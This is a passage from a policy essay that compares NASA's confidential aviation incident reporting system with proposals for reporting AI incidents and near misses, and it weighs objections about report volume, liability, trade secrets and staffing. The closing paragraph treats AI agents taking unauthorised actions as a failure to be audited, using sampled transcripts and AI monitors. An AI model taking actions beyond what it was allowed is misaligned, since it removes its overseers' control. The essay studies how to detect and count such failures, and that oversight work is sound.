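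The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and promised, with some exceptions, not to discipline people for what they reported. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes misgivings about the FAA both collecting the reports and enforcing the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports instead, and ASRS opened in April 1976.

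The protection is generous but has limits. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if all of these hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified
- the FAA has found no other violation by the same person in the previous five years
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

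Reports have led to many small repairs. After a report of confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, for example, the airport promised to repaint and enlarge the "X" on a piece of closed pavement. By the end of 2023, NASA had sent 7,436 alerts about such problems to airports, the FAA and others, about one for every 280 reports it received.

NASA's confidential aviation incident reports can't be used to calculate how dangerous flying is. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the data as statistically valid when it is not, and that claims based on the number of reports need caution. NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes such reports as a complement to statistical and monitoring data, most useful for learning why a system failed or a person made a mistake.

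The number of reports to the programme can change for reasons other than safety. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Reports also fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

NASA protects people who report to ASRS by removing everything that could identify them and then destroying the original report. This suits a system with hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI models. Removing a company's name would hide little unless the details of the model were removed too, and then nobody could tell which version had failed. GovAI also wants developers to preserve data, so an AI scheme would need to protect people who report without destroying the evidence.

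### Objections to lower thresholds

The most common objection to making near misses reportable is that authorities would receive more trivial reports than they could handle. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body that leading AI developers founded, warns that people confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and that the result may be too broad to act on. It accepts that near misses can matter for safety, but thinks voluntary channels generally suit them better than formal reports.

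Aviation partly supports the industry's view, since ASRS is voluntary. It also shows that an organisation can handle a large number of reports. ASRS handled 408 per working day in 2023. Two analysts look at each report within five working days, and several reports of the same event are combined into one record. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database. Banking offers another model, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* notes that the Basel II rules use data on near misses as an input to banks' risk management.

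A voluntary reporting channel for AI could help people learn from failures, especially if engineers could use it without their employer's permission. It would be a poor basis for estimating a failure rate, because nobody would know what share of events people reported. A law could instead reduce the volume of reports by requiring only quarterly totals for minor near misses, with full reports on a random sample that the authority selects. The authority would then have fewer documents to read and a better idea of how often each kind of failure occurs.

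Fear of liability is a more serious obstacle. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. A candid report about a near miss could also help a plaintiff who sues after a later accident. GovAI proposes testing a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report early and candidly. The conditions on such protection in aviation suggest how to keep the rule from excusing recklessness. Protection could require reporting by a short deadline and end if the same failure happened again, and it should not cover accidents. A regulator's promise would still not stop private lawsuits, so the legislature would have to decide whether plaintiffs could use the reports in court.

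Developers may also object that exposure figures are trade secrets, since the number of tasks reveals how fast a product is growing and perhaps what it costs to run. This objection has some force, but it applies more to publishing the figures than to reporting them. Developers could give an authority the exact figures in confidence, and the authority could publish failure rates or broad ranges, though outsiders would then have to trust its calculations. Waymo publishes its mileage and still competes, although a robotaxi company with a good safety record has more to gain from openness than a developer with a bad one.

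The last objection is that the authorities have too few staff. New York's AI office hired its first full-time employee only in September 2026, while NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. An office of that size could not investigate hundreds of near misses, and if legislators lowered the threshold without paying for more staff, most of the reports would go unread. But exposure figures would take little work to collect, because each developer would send a short table instead of hundreds of reports.

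A small office could also check some of the record itself. If its inspectors picked 3,000 transcripts of agents' work at random and found no unauthorised action, they could use the 3/n rule to put the rate below about one in 1,000, provided they would have recognised one. The result would not depend on what the developer chose to report. To rule out a rate above one in a million, they would need three million transcripts. Only another AI system could read that many, and the inspectors would first have to measure how often it misses unauthorised actions.
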